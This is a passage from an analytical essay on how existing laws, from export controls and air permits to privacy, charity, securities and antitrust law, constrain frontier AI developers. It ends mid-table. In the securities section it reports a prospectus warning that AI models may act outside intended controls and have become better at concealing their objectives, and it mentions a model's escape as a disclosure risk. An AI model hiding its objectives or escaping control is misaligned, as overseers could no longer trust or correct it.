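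Character.ai's bankruptcy is better evidence of what happens to injured people. A buyer chosen at auction on December 1 is to pay more than $32 million for the app, its models and its brand, and Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of the $32 million, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two sales would therefore bring in $44.7 million in cash, enough for seven awards the size of KGM's. Less will be available in practice, because secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, and injured people share whatever is left with the other ordinary creditors.

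They probably can't sue the new owner either. The company is selling its assets free of all claims, to the fullest extent the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract the winning bidder signed in November, before the auction raised the price, required a court finding that the buyer is not liable for users' past interactions with the bots. The bankruptcy court will consider the sales on December 7 and 8. If it approves them, the chatbots will keep running under an owner who isn't liable for the earlier deaths. Families do better if they can find a second defendant. Garcia also sued Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders two months earlier, and Judge Conway let claims against Google proceed.

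### A harm larger than the company

Even the largest developers, which could pay thousands of ordinary awards, could not pay for a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, through a pandemic or a collapse of essential computer systems. The expected loss is $5 billion. A company worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day on the stock market, could pay at most 35% of the damage, so its own expected cost is $1.75 billion. Its actual expected cost would be lower, because its shares would be worth very little after the catastrophe.

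The gap affects which precautions the company takes. A $2 billion precaution that removed the risk would be worth buying, because it would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion. But it would save the company only $1.75 billion, so a company guided by liability alone would not buy it.

Insurers normally help with this problem by charging more for riskier activities and inspecting what they cover, but no insurer could cover this risk in full. The shortfall of $3.25 trillion is several times the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers. According to press reports in 2025, OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk, or 0.006% of $5 trillion.

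Insurers have been pulling back from covering even ordinary AI claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and a category of harm that includes defamation, when these arise from generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for the last category. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for certain professional and management policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Insurers are cautious partly because they count on losses happening separately, and a single faulty model may injure thousands of policyholders' customers at once. The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, and may make them more careful about which systems they buy.

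### Gabriel Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that because a developer may be unable to pay after a catastrophe, courts should charge it for the risk earlier, in cases where it can pay. If an AI system caused a smaller accident in a way that showed its developer had risked something far worse, the jury would award compensation for the accident and add punitive damages to reflect the uninsurable harm the developer had risked. Weil would allow punitive damages without proof of malice or recklessness, which most states now require. He would also make developers of dangerous systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance.

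In the example, punitive damages have to cover an expected $3.25 billion. If the same flaw has a one-in-ten chance of first causing an accident that does $100 million of harm, the punitive award would have to be $32.5 billion, because a tenth of that is $3.25 billion. The table leaves out the $100 million, which the company would owe in any case.

| Rule | What the company pays | Its expected cost | Buys the $2 billion precaution? |
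|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment, if that were possible | $5 trillion after a catastrophe | $5 billion | Yes |
| Liability limited by its assets | At most $1.75 trillion | $1.75 billion | No |
| Weil's proposal | The same, plus $32.5 billion after the smaller accident | $5 billion | Yes |
| Weil's proposal, with punitive damages capped at nine times compensation | The same, plus $900 million | $1.84 billion | No |

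The last row shows a serious legal obstacle. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 325 times the compensation. A defender of the proposal could cite a 1993 decision in which the Court upheld punitive damages of 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But those damages were $10 million and the defendant had deliberately acted in bad faith, so the decision is a weak precedent for charging a careful company $32.5 billion.

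Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. Experts disagree widely about such numbers, and changing 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would cut the punitive award from $32.5 billion to $325 million. A regulator deciding how much safety to demand would face the same uncertainty, but it could revise its estimate every year, while a jury decides once. Some economists would add that developers capture only part of the benefit of their models, so making them pay for all of the risk might lead them to hold back systems that would do more good than harm.

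The proposal's most basic difficulty is that it depends on a smaller accident happening first. If a system behaves well until it fails completely, no court will have had an earlier case in which to charge the developer for the risk. Even so, a developer would have reason to act before any court ruled if it thought an accident that revealed the risk was likely and believed that judges would impose the award, though no American court has yet imposed one.

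## Laws on chips, data centres and government purchasing

Under Weil's proposal, a developer would pay only after an accident. Some older laws apply much earlier, because training a frontier model takes physical inputs that a government can withhold, such as advanced chips, a building to house them and hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Governments also decide whose models they buy. Most of these laws require prior approval, the same requirement that stopped 23andMe and Flytenow.

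### Who needs a licence for advanced chips

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 continues powers that Congress first granted in peacetime in 1949. It lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decide which goods need a licence for which destinations. BIS extended these controls to AI chips, which the act does not mention, by writing rules that it can change without waiting for Congress. Few of the laws that platforms faced could be adapted so quickly.

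| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China | Nvidia, the main maker, designed a slightly weaker chip, the H800 |
| October 2023 | New thresholds that covered the H800 | Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 |
| January 2025 | Planned licensing for most of the world, and for the weights (learned parameters) of the most powerful closed models | A new administration dropped the plan in May, days before companies had to comply |
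| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | The government relented in July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200, a far stronger chip that BIS had normally refused to license | Nvidia could apply to sell it to China |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote access and for five more countries | Data centres must get a licence or cut off access |

BIS (2026) said the November rule aimed to stop companies from getting round the earlier restrictions through data centres in third countries. Previously, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent the same chip in a Malaysian data centre and use it over the internet. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre now needs a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate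 parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the user has an American headquarters or parent. The deadline for data centres is February 17, 2027, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's news summary of work by a chip research firm.

An American developer that trains its models in the United States needs none of these licences. It can buy as many chips as it can afford, and the November rule may help it by keeping Chinese customers from competing for the same chips.

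### Smuggling and Chinese progress

A company that breaks the export rules risks a civil penalty of about $375,000 or twice the value of the sale, whichever is larger, and its staff risk up to 20 years in prison. If a smuggler makes a hypothetical 30% profit, a fine of twice the sale deters only when the chance of paying it is above 15%. The chance has probably been lower, because a server can pass through several shell companies after a lawful first sale, and in 2025 BIS had one officer posted abroad to check shipments across Southeast Asia and Australia.

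Estimates of smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has since estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is about a million chips, at about 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling. Nobody can check either figure directly, but even the lower estimates would be enough for a large training run.

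The government's actions on chip controls have also conflicted. In November 2026 The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. The same month BIS published the remote-access rule, which BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that House Democrats were seeking records on whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore into the possible diversion of Nvidia chips.

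Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule. By December 2026, the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public American ones. The gap might have been smaller, or gone, without the controls, so this doesn't prove that they failed. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Benchmarks also measure the best model a company can make, while a chip shortage may do more harm to its ability to serve customers or run many experiments at once.

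The controls score a 2 for Chinese developers' use of restricted chips. The developers have trained on weaker chips, rented chips abroad or paid smugglers, which they wouldn't have done if Nvidia could sell to them freely. The November rule may raise the score. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since BIS issued the rule. But SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese labs to move their training back to China and use foreign data centres to run finished models, so the rule could mostly relocate their training rather than stop it.

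### Electricity and land

A large data centre in the United States usually needs three permissions, none of which concerns the AI models it runs. The local utility has to agree to connect it to the grid, and may first need to build a substation. The city or county has to allow the building under its zoning rules. If the company burns gas on site for power or installs large diesel generators for emergencies, it also needs an air permit.

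Since 1977, the Clean Air Act of 1970 has required companies to get a permit before they start building a major source of air pollution. Gas turbines usually count as major if they can emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The applicant must show that it will use the best available pollution controls, and the agency has up to a year to decide once the application is complete. Smaller sources get a simpler permit, so companies often accept a cap on operating hours to stay under the limit.

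The waits can be long, although they rarely fall on training itself.

| Place | Cause | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis, xAI | First large grid connection, 2024–2025 | 11 months, during which gas turbines supplied the power |
| Memphis, xAI | County air permit, 2025 | 6 months, with turbines already running |
| St. Charles, Missouri | Moratorium on new data centres, adopted August 2025 | 12 months |
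| Singapore | National pause on new data centres, 2019–2022 | 30 months |
| Dublin | Pause on new grid connections, 2021–2025 | 49 months |
| Northern Virginia | Queue for the largest grid connections, as of 2024 | Up to 84 months |

Companies respond to a local refusal by going elsewhere. During Singapore's pause, developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, which is partly why Malaysia now matters to American export control. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre, and its developer pursued the project outside the city limits. A refusal therefore scores a 3 for building on that site and close to 0 for training. That could change if many places refused at once, because the number of sites with enough power is limited.

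### xAI's turbines in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI announced in June 2024 that it would build a data centre called Colossus in an old appliance factory in south-west Memphis, near the mostly Black neighbourhood of Boxtown. Within months it had 100,000 chips running there, although the grid could not yet power them. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal power company, approved 150 megawatts that November, and the new substation opened around May 2025.

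In the meantime xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers without an air permit. The county health department accepted them as temporary equipment, under an exemption for movable engines that stay in one place for less than a year. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, photographed 35 turbines from the air, and thermal images showed 33 giving off heat. The center argued that the exemption had never covered turbines of this size.

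In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce it. About two weeks later the county granted xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines with pollution controls. xAI was already removing some of its other turbines because the substation had opened. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected the reading of the exemption that xAI had relied on. By then the company had installed more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre. The NAACP sued over those in April 2026.

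The cost test helps explain why xAI didn't wait. The act allows penalties of up to about $124,000 a day for each violation, or $45 million a year. Colossus reached 200,000 chips in early 2025, which cost about $6 billion at $30,000 each. If the chips lose their value over five years, leaving them idle wastes $100 million a month. On these rough figures, the maximum penalty for a year-long violation is less than the cost of two weeks' delay. A court could treat each of the 35 turbines as a separate violation, which would raise the maximum to about $1.6 billion a year, but judges seldom impose anything near the maximum.

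The air permit scores a 1 for its effect on the training of xAI's models, because there is no sign that it delayed a training run. It did lead xAI to put pollution controls on the permanent turbines, which matters to people in Boxtown but does not affect what the models can do.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government has a different kind of power as a customer. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. It gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The company thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and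 that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within a week, the Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

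The government designated Anthropic under two statutes. Jones Walker, a law firm, explains that one covers only the Pentagon's sensitive systems, while the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across federal purchasing and sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to go to two courts. In March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) blocked the measures before it and observed that the label had never been used on a domestic company. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military during a conflict.

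The final rulings also conflict.

| | California, August 27, 2026 | Washington appeals court, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Pentagon purchasing law, first enacted in 2011 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate one |
| Does it require bad intent? | Yes, the law is aimed at covert acts | No, by two votes to one |
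| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated for criticism | No violation |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The difference in wording partly explains this. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the appeals majority defined "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. On that reading, a supplier that openly enforces a limit in its contract can be a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts. CCIA filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its account of the ruling matches ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

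The judges also disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon. In California, Judge Rita Lin examined its evidence in detail. The whole justification was a four-page memorandum by the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, although Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The official warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic showed that it cannot reach or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The day after the designation, the same official emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a contract. The appeals majority deferred much more to the Pentagon's judgment on national security.

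The Pentagon had a reasonable concern. Its negotiator said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the department phoned for approval at the time, and no commander would want to depend on that call. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, but she found the punishment that went beyond this unlawful.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the judges will probably agree, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November.

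### What the designation changed

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.3% of the revenue Anthropic reported in April. Anthropic faced a greater threat from the pressure on other companies to avoid it. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation, and Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 if all the measures stood. Hegseth's ban on military contractors having any dealings with Anthropic would have made thousands of companies act as enforcers, much as card networks did against counterfeit software. The government later conceded that he had no legal authority for the ban. It also accepted that contractors could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley.

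The designation provisionally scores a 3 for its effect on the sale of Claude to the Pentagon. The department cancelled its contracts and began removing the model, although journalists reported in April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was using Anthropic's newer Mythos model. The designation scores only a 1 for its effect on the conduct the Pentagon wanted to change, because Anthropic kept both limits even though it lost the contracts.

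This older law bound a frontier developer within days, which copyright and injury law have not done, and it did so because the developer had restricted dangerous uses of its model. People who think elected officials should decide how an army uses its tools may see nothing wrong with that. But a law's strength is not evidence that it makes AI safer. The case may also affect competitors after it ends. A Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 requires an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, and developers that want those contracts have now seen what can happen if they object.

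Ordinary government purchasing rules can also require prior approval of a frontier model. Before the Pentagon installs a new version of Claude, the department and its cloud suppliers test it and must approve it. The approval covers only the copy that the government buys, and Anthropic can release the same model to the public without it.

### Emergency production powers

At the February meeting Hegseth also threatened to use the 1950 Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits. Judge Lin pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The government never used the act against Anthropic, so no court has ruled on how it applies to an AI model.

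Under the act's main power, the government can require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before any other. It can also allocate scarce materials and facilities, which could include chips and data-centre capacity. A separate provision lets it demand information from industry. In 2023 the Biden administration used that provision in an executive order requiring developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

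| Demand on a developer | Could the act compel it? |
|---|---|
| Serve the military before other customers | Probably, for a service it already sells |
| Give up chips or computing time for defence work | Probably, if the government can show the need |
| Report training runs and test results | Probably, as in 2023, though no court ruled on it |
| Supply an existing model without its usual limits on use | Doubtful |
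| Retrain a model to remove its safeguards | Very doubtful |
| Pass a safety test before release | No clear power |
| Hand over the company | No |

Hegseth had the fourth row in mind. Under the regulations, a company may turn down a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could argue that its two limits are regular terms, and that a Claude trained without safeguards is a product it doesn't make. The government would answer that a supplier can't defeat the act by writing its objections into its standard contract. As for the last row, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The act's own seizure powers lapsed in 1953.

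The act's penalties are surprisingly light. Wilfully breaking its priority rules carries a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, and only the prison term would worry the head of a frontier developer. Congress also has to renew most of the act every few years.

### The checklist applied

The table uses the same features and marks as the platform cases. Many of the entries are judgments, especially the halves.

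| Law and conduct | Grade | Organised claimant | One company liable | High sum | Prior approval | Intermediary | Cheap to detect | No way out | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls: Chinese use of restricted chips | 2 | ½ | ½ | Y | Y | Y | ½ | ½ | Scale and place |
| Air permits: power for xAI's training | 1 | Y | Y | ½ | Y | – | Y | – | Timing and place |
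| Grid and zoning: building on a refused site | 3 | Y | Y | – | Y | Y | Y | ½ | Place and timing |
| Supply-chain designation: selling Claude to the Pentagon | 3, provisional | Y | Y | ½ | ½ | Y | Y | ½ | Limits on use |
| Defense Production Act: priority for the military | Untested | Y | Y | – | – | ½ | Y | ½ | Scale and timing |

Air permits have most of the features but did little, because the county accepted an exemption that let xAI run its turbines before applying for a permit. The federal agency has since rejected that exemption, so the next company to try this faces a stronger law, if someone enforces it.

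None of the five makes a developer train a model more safely. An air-quality official who suspected that a model was dangerous could not refuse a permit for that reason. Delaying a data centre may still give researchers and legislators more time, but it affects careful and careless developers alike. A developer in a hurry may also cut its testing to make up for the delay.

Export licences come closest to a safety rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions to them. The plan it dropped in 2025 would have required foreign data centres to meet security standards in return for easier access to chips, partly to prevent the theft of model weights. BIS could impose similar conditions without a new statute, but they would apply to data centres abroad, and the largest American developers do most of their training in the United States.

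## Privacy, competition and company law applied to AI developers

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers personal information such as names and biographical details even when it is public online, so developers need a legal basis to train AI models on it. In 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy after the country's data protection regulator issued an order under the GDPR.

### ChatGPT in Italy

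On March 20, 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. The regulator also objected that OpenAI had no legal ground for training on personal data and did not check users' ages.

OpenAI restored the service on April 28. By then it had published a notice about its use of personal data in training and added an age check at sign-up. It had also given all European users a form to keep their chats out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. People could have false information about themselves erased, but OpenAI said correcting it was "technically impossible" (The Next Web, 2023). The Italian regulator, the Garante, still required OpenAI to introduce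 an age verification system by September 30 and to advertise people's rights on radio, on television and in newspapers.

The regulation scores a 3 for ChatGPT in Italy during those four weeks and a 2 afterwards. Some users got around the block. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for evading blocks rose.

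The fine that followed had much less effect. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for training without an adequate legal ground and failing to inform users. This was the first generative AI fine under the GDPR, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). A Rome court suspended the fine three months later and annulled it on March 18, 2026, along with an order to run a media campaign.

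The court found that Italy had no authority to decide the matter, not that OpenAI had obeyed the law, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains. When the investigation began, OpenAI had no European office, so any national regulator could act against it. In February 2024 its Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users' data, which put Ireland's regulator in the lead. A developer may therefore be able to change its regulator in the middle of a case by opening an office. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that there had been one fine and that it did not survive.

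### Training on Facebook and Instagram posts

Meta planned to start training its models in June 2024 on Europeans' public posts. It postponed the training after the privacy group noyb complained in 11 countries and the Irish regulator asked it to wait. The Irish regulator then asked the board of European regulators for an opinion, which the board issued that December. The board accepted that a developer could rely on its "legitimate interest" in training if the data were necessary and people's rights did not outweigh that interest. It also warned that a regulator could order a developer to erase a model trained unlawfully.

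Meta announced that it would start training its AI on users' public posts on May 27, 2025, a new date, and offered a form that let users object. On May 23, a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an injunction. The judges thought Meta's interest outweighed that of users, partly because the posts were already public and users could keep theirs out. The form is less useful to people who appear in other users' posts and may never hear of it.

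European law delayed Meta's training by about 11 months and gave users a right to object that Meta does not offer Americans. That supports a weak 2, because Meta got most of the data it wanted. The Irish regulator was tougher on Elon Musk's X, which had started using Europeans' posts to train its Grok model without waiting. The regulator took X to court in August 2024, and within days X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected over the previous three months.

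### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has required companies to destroy not only data they obtained unlawfully but also the models and other products they built from it. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. The recipients include:

| Company | Year | What the company had to delete, besides data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, political consultancy | 2019 | Algorithms derived from Facebook users' data |
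| Everalbum, photo app | 2021 | Face-recognition models trained on users' photos |
| WW (Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Algorithms built on data from children under 13 |
| Edmodo, school platform | 2023 | Models built on children's data without parents' consent |
| Ring, doorbell cameras | 2023 | Models derived from customers' videos that staff had reviewed unlawfully |
| Rite Aid, pharmacy chain | 2023 | Algorithms developed from shoppers' faces |
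| X-Mode and InMarket, location data | 2024 | Products made from people's movements |
| Avast, antivirus software | 2024 | Algorithms derived from browsing histories |

Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not defend itself, and the other companies settled. No court has therefore decided in a contested case how far the FTC can take this remedy. The models were also small and easy to replace. Everalbum had already closed its app and said that its newest model used none of the photos.

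A frontier model would be a much harder case. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer trained one on ten trillion words and obtained ten million of them unlawfully. The unlawful share is one part in a million, and nobody knows how to remove its influence reliably without retraining the model. The Cambridge Analytica order covered work that originated from the data "in whole or in part". Read literally, that wording would require the developer to delete the entire model. It might also require deleting the model's successors, since developers often train new models on the output of old ones. A judge could well find this disproportionate, as the judge in Google's advertising case did when asked to order a sale.

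Timing is also an obstacle, because developers replace their models every few months while a contested case takes years. The order might reach a model that nobody uses any more. If the developer had published the model's weights, copies would survive on thousands of other people's computers. An order early in a case could still work by barring the developer from selling a new model until it had retrained it without the disputed data. Even a small chance of that would worry a developer more than a €15 million fine. The remedy has not yet been tested against any frontier model.

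### OpenAI's charitable duties

A regulator using privacy law has to identify a problem with particular data. But charity law gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California a say in how OpenAI is run, because OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit incorporated in Delaware and based in California. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Members of the public can't sue to enforce this duty, so the state attorney general does it for them.

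In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of its business. It gave up that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of both states. In October they allowed a revised plan, under which the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of a new company. Their main conditions were:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
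- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can require precautions, up to halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may observe the company's board meetings but not be a member of that board.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before significant changes to its governance.
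- OpenAI must stay in California and continue to reduce risks to teenagers.

Charity law scores a 2 because OpenAI gave up something it wanted and had already announced. No other existing law in the AI record has given the power to stop a release to a body with a duty to ignore profit. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the committee would have to overrule its own colleagues. Google and Meta were never charities, so this law gives nobody similar power over them.

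Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, tried to enforce the charity's purpose himself. He sued in August 2024, alleging that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had turned the charity into a business for their own gain. In May 2026, after a trial of about three weeks, a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so the alleged harm had to occur after August 2021 for the first claim and after August 2022 for the second. The American Bazaar gives a cut-off of November 2021 for a third claim.

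Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the finding. Free Press Journal's *The judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits* reports that neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, and that Musk said he would appeal. His own AI company competes with OpenAI, which gave him the means and a motive to sue but also made it easy to doubt his concern for the charity. The attorneys general got their conditions without a trial because OpenAI wanted to complete its restructuring and could not safely do so if they objected.

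### What Anthropic owes its shareholders

Anthropic became a listed company on November 19, 2026. American law already prohibited it from deceiving private investors. Listing required it to publish audited accounts and report regularly on its business risks, and it created a large class of shareholders who can sue.

One of the two main kinds of claim investors have covers the prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells them shares. If the prospectus contains a false statement about something important, or omits a fact that the law requires, buyers can recover their losses from the company without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. Damages can't exceed the offer price. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion. If its shares fell to 10% below the offer price because a misstatement came to light, the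 claim could reach $8.1 billion, more than five times the company's copyright settlement.

The other claim covers everything the company says later and is harder to win. Shareholders must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money because the truth came out. A 1995 law protects forecasts that carry proper warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering.

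A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2018 Alphabet found a flaw that had exposed the data of Google+ users, and it told investors that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court let shareholders sue, and Alphabet paid $350 million in 2024. Facebook faced a similar suit because it had warned that outsiders could misuse data when Cambridge Analytica had already done so.

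Anthropic's prospectus leaves less room for such a claim. Its warnings run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that might act "outside of our intended controls" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The filing also warns that models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how well they are aligned.

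Still, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the danger, mentioning extinction only briefly. The State of AI, a news site, suggested before the filing that a senior researcher's public statements about extinction could be used to contradict a milder prospectus. But shareholders would struggle to prove they were deceived about an opinion they could read online. They would have a much stronger case if the company had hidden a test result or failed to report a model's escape.

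Disclosure law gives Anthropic a reason to describe a danger, but only indirectly a reason to reduce it. Damages under that law go to investors, not to the people a model injures. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues for a second prospectus on the risks to people other than investors.

Company law deals with safety more directly. In 2019, in a case about contaminated ice cream that killed three people, Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the central safety risk of their business. Shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf if they don't, though proving bad faith is difficult. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, holders of $2 million of shares in a listed company of this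 kind can sue to enforce that balance. If a special class of shares keeps Anthropic's founders in charge, as Mowshowitz expects, a lawsuit may be the only way for those shareholders to enforce it.

Most of these suits at listed technology firms have led to payments without changing the business. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta directors settled a claim over Cambridge Analytica for $190 million, after shareholders had sought about $8 billion. Alphabet made a larger change the same year, when it settled a suit over its competition cases by agreeing to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to make a board committee responsible for it. Securities and company law score 1 for the platforms in general, and perhaps 2 for Alphabet's internal controls.

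### An unlawful agreement to be careful

Competition law could make developers less cautious. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that will leave customers with worse products for their money, but they don't object to any company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

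American law treats an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce much like an agreement to fix prices. The subscribers must first prove that the companies made such an agreement. Four executives endorsing the same essay is more than coincidence, but they could support an idea in public without promising their rivals to act on it. The subscribers must also show that the companies did slow down and that this harmed customers.

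If they succeed, the court awards them three times their loss, and any one of the companies may have to pay the whole amount. As an invented example, suppose 20 million people pay $240 a year and slower progress makes the service worth 5% less to them. They would lose $240 million a year, so the companies would owe $720 million for each year of the slowdown. The largest developers could afford that. The law also allows prison sentences of up to ten years, although prosecutors usually seek them only for secret cartels.

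Safety is a poor defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public and asked only whether the ban reduced competition. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition. Others think courts can already use ordinary antitrust principles to distinguish a narrow safety agreement from a cartel. The legal risk depends heavily on what the companies do together.

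| Action by competing developers | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
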